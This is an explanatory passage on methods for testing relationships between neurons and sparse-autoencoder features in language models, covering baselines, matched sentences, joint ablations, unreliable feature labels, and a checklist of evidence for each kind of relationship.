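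An analyst could apply this method to pairs by using one unit's activity as the label. The method would then tend to exclude pairs that are associated only because a third unit is active with both. An association caused by topic will reappear in new documents on the same subjects, so none of these corrections removes it unless the features in the test capture the topic.

### A different corpus

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) compared the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT across different datasets. Depending on the dataset, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meanings of songs, objects in containers or historical dates. An analyst who used only one dataset would have had a clear but misleading label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

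Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same effect for linear combinations of activations, which are sums of several neurons' values, each multiplied by a fixed weight. A sparse autoencoder feature also starts from a weighted sum of activations, so switching from neurons to features doesn't by itself remove the risk.

The researchers trace the illusion to two causes. The first is the geometry of BERT's activation space. If similar sentences lie close together, the sentences furthest along almost any direction will resemble one another. The second is that a typical corpus covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences, so a different group of similar sentences can be furthest along the same direction in each corpus.

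*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) concludes that researchers should choose datasets carefully or confirm explanations on several. Cammarata's recent argument suggests that neuron 221 may instead have a single function nobody has recognised. Even then, the labels from single datasets would be wrong.

The same thing can happen with pairs. A feature for birth dates and one for professions might have a lift of 8 in an encyclopedia, where biographies often begin with both, but only 1.1 in chatbot conversations. The first figure would mostly reflect how people write biographies. But a relationship can be real and still limited to one kind of text, as with the German neuron, so the analyst should test the pair separately in each corpus and report where it holds.

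### Matched sentences

Matched sentences can differ in just one way, while two corpora differ in many. Suppose a unit is active at the full stop of "The dog chased the cat", and the analyst thinks it records that the dog did the chasing. The table gives four possible explanations and shows when the unit should be active under each.

| Sentence | Both animals are mentioned | The dog comes first | The dog has the role of chaser | The text claims that the dog chased the cat |
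|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog chased the cat. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cat was chased by the dog. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The cat chased the dog. | Yes | No | No | No |
| The dog was chased by the cat. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The dog never chased the cat. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A paraphrase such as the passive should preserve the relationship, and swapping the animals should break it. The expected effect of negation depends on the claim, because the dog still has the role of chaser in the negated sentence, but the text denies that the chase happened. The analyst should write down the predictions in advance, because it is easy to explain away an awkward result afterwards.

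In principle, these five sentences could separate the four explanations, but real activations are noisy, so the test needs many animals and verbs. Suppose the activation moves in the predicted direction in 30 of 40 matched pairs. If both directions were equally likely, 30 or more pairs would move that way in about one of every 900 such tests.

Swapping one word can reveal a bad label. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) describe a feature in Llama 3.1 8B with the automatic label "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It was mainly active after "cup of" or "drank", including in "cup of poison", and wasn't active on "coffee" alone. The feature depended much more on the preceding words than on the drink.

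Matched sentences can also fail for reasons unrelated to the unit. In "After the politician arrived the bill", the bill can't be the object of "arrived", but Pythia's preference for a comma over "was" fell to about zero instead of reversing. Hanna and Mueller note that such a sentence would normally have a comma after "arrived", and that "was" is only one of many possible continuations. An analyst should therefore check that the model handles the matched sentences as expected before using them to judge a unit.

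### Why correlation doesn't predict an intervention

A relationship can pass all of these checks and still make no difference to the model's output. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that ranked first on a correlation-based measure barely changed this probability, while removing the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

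They chose this example after seeing the results, but their broader comparison supports the same conclusion. When removing a feature had any effect, an estimate based on gradients predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases. A prediction based on how the feature varied with the output was right in only 17–35%. This may be partly because the second method used only the last token, so it predicted no change for features that were inactive there.

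Guo and colleagues also prove that observations alone generally can't determine what an intervention will do. Suppose three activations are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and the outputs are 1, 2 and 3. The output might be the first number, or the first number plus ten times the second, and both rules fit the data. If a researcher raises the second number by 1, the output stays the same under the first rule and rises by 10 under the second. Distinguishing the two rules therefore requires an intervention or a gradient.

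### Removing two units together

Removing one unit at a time doesn't show whether two units work together. For that, the researcher also has to remove both and calculate

excess = cost of removing both − cost of removing A − cost of removing B

Suppose removing A lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 0.2, removing B lowers it by 0.3, and removing both lowers it by 1.4. The joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 1.4 − (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.9.

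| Possible explanation | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of both | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The units contribute separately | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Each can partly replace the other | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Both are needed for the same step | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| A acts only through B | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.3 |

A positive excess suggests redundancy, as with the cue words "cheque" and "account". A negative excess suggests overlap, where removing one unit already causes some of the damage that removing the other would cause. To test whether A acts through B, researchers can remove A and see whether B's activation changes. The excess is the earlier interaction formula with its sign reversed, because it measures losses instead of activations.

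In an example on the Transformer Circuits Thread, two similar features for "green" are active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changes the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other has no effect. The second feature might be irrelevant to the answer, or it might matter only when the first is missing. Inhibiting both at once would help distinguish these cases.

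The same calculation works for amplification. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a self-published steering project, found that amplifying several Eiffel Tower features at once was only slightly better than amplifying a single well-chosen one. The features' effects seem to overlap, although the project didn't calculate an excess.

### When the excess misleads

A positive excess can come from the measurement scale. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the right one leads by 5 logits, and units A and B each contribute 2 of those logits. Removing either unit lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 0.042, because the model is still almost certain. Removing both lowers it by 0.307, for an excess of 0.223. In logits, the drops are 2, 2 and 4, so the excess is zero. The researcher should therefore calculate the excess on both scales.

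Backup components can make two units appear to replace each other when they can't, or hide the effects of both. A third unit, C, might compensate for the loss of A or of B, but not for the loss of both. A and B would then have a positive excess even if neither can replace the other. If C can compensate for both, removing them together might have almost no effect, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that they do nothing. Researchers can prevent this compensation by holding the other units at their normal values, much as Kamath and colleagues froze attention in the heads they weren't testing.

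Ablation can also put the model in a state that it never reaches on real text. Hanna and Mueller consider it unprincipled to set neurons to zero, but accept it for sparse features, which are nonzero only when they move the activation away from its average. Even with features, removing two takes the model further from its normal state than removing one, which alone could produce a positive excess. Replacing the values with those from a matched sentence is safer. The researcher should also remove, say, 100 other pairs with similar individual effects. An excess of 0.9 stands out if theirs is usually between −0.1 and 0.1, but not if it is often around 0.8.

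Researchers disagree about a related problem with experiments that replace only part of an activation, such as the swaps of names and countries. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that such changes can work through pathways the model doesn't normally use, which they called an "interpretability illusion". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. It attributes the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. Testing the same change on new words and tasks offers some protection whichever side is right.

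### What random directions can achieve

A baseline repeats the analysis on something that shouldn't contain the relationship. If the baseline gives much the same result, the original result isn't evidence for the relationship.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had partly random components. One version kept each feature's direction close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. It scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On a test that edits facts by changing features, it scored 0.73 and ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72.

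The rule lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target that started at a right angle, so these results are less alarming than they sound. When the directions stayed fixed, the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary features. Learning the directions therefore helps, but random ones do well enough that one successful edit is weak evidence for a feature. An analyst could run the same search for relationships on an autoencoder with fixed random directions and compare the number of pairs found.

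Random directions can also be a bad baseline. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) drew random directions that varied in the same way as a model's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, one dimension accounted for 59% of the variance, so nearly all the random directions pointed along it. The study measured how much of each direction lay in a small space of moral concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95th percentile for random directions was 0.26 in OLMo-3 but 0.92 in Qwen, a score that hardly any real direction could have exceeded.

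The participation ratio can warn of this problem:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance along one of the activations' principal directions, which are uncorrelated. Ten equal variances give a ratio of 10. If one direction has 91% of the variance and the other nine have 1% each, the ratio is about 1.2. Qwen's ratio was 1.0, and it rose to 39 after Reblitz-Richardson divided each dimension by its standard deviation. The study also recommends a positive control, a case where the relationship is known to exist. If the method can't distinguish that case from the baseline, failing to find a relationship elsewhere isn't evidence that there is none. The evidence comes from a single research programme.

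### Shuffled text, untrained models and word counts

Shuffling the tokens within each sentence keeps the words but destroys their order. If two units are just as strongly related afterwards, their relationship doesn't depend on grammar. A weaker relationship is harder to interpret, because shuffled text is unlike the text the model was trained on.

An untrained model has the same architecture but random weights. It still has a different vector for each word, so a unit that responds to "salt" may often be active in the same sentences as one that responds to "pepper". If the pair is as strongly related in the untrained model as in the trained one, the text or the architecture probably explains the relationship. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) used a similar comparison for explanations that highlight input words, and found that those for trained and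 random models didn't differ in the way researchers would expect.

Word counts are the simplest baseline. Suppose a coffee feature and a cup feature have a lift of 38, and the words "coffee" and "cup" have a lift of 40 in the same text. The features then add little to the word counts. To test whether the coffee feature adds information beyond the words, the analyst can predict the cup feature's activity from the words in each sentence, then check on held-out text whether including the coffee feature improves the prediction.

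### Coffee, coffins and unstable features

Ronge and colleagues began by trying to reproduce the results of *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features in each of the 32 layers. They reproduced the basic results. A coffee feature in layer 18 was active on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they amplified it, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

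Other features were less reliable:

- A feature in layer 29 with the label "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, a sentence about a funeral mentioned a casket instead.
- Layer 18 had five features with labels about coffee. The researchers chose ten terms to fit each label, but the matching feature was the most active one for only two of the five sets.
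- Amplifying a tennis feature by a factor of 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer. A factor of 2 produced tennis.
- A feature for the health effects of coffee led to coffee at a factor of 5, but to hot tea at 6.
- A feature with a label about climate change was active on more than 96% of tokens.

Such failures could easily create false relationships. The layer 29 feature would probably activate in the same sentences as a funeral feature, and an analyst who relied on the labels might look for a connection between funerals and coffee.

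The study doesn't show how common these failures are, and Ronge and colleagues say their examples aren't a representative sample. They found more than 150 features with labels that mention coffee, so we should expect some odd ones. The steering examples show one continuation for each setting, so the switch to soccer may be partly due to chance. The "coff" case is stronger evidence against the automatic label than against the feature, because suppressing the feature had the effect its activations would predict.

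Ronge and colleagues conclude that researchers should prioritize predicting and controlling a model's output. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of features, reporting that steering with them can match LoRA, a common finetuning method, if researchers select and label the features properly. The paper responds to an earlier benchmark, not to Ronge and colleagues, but the need for proper labels is consistent with their complaint about automatic ones.

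### A checklist for the four relationships

The table lists the minimum evidence needed to support each kind of relationship. In every case, the final test should use different sentences from those used to find the relationship.

| Relationship | Least evidence | False finding to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation | The pair passes false-discovery control and a held-out test. The association remains among sentences of similar topic and length, appears in a second corpus, and is stronger than word counts would predict. | Two units that are active in texts on the same subject |
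| Context dependence | The unit's activation changes when other words change and its own token stays the same. It stays stable under paraphrases that keep the relevant context. The test replaces possible cue words in pairs as well as singly. | A unit that responds to its token alone, or a cue hidden by a redundant one |
| Influence | Changing one unit changes the other unit or the output in the predicted direction, and by more than comparable control units do. A claim that two units work together also needs a joint ablation, with the excess measured in logits as well as log-probability. | A correlation with no effect, or damage caused by an unnatural activation |
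| Binding | The activation follows the role when word order changes, and changes when the roles are swapped. This holds for new nouns and verbs. Altering that part of the activation changes the model's answer about who did what. | A unit that tracks the first noun, the word "by" or the mere presence of both concepts |
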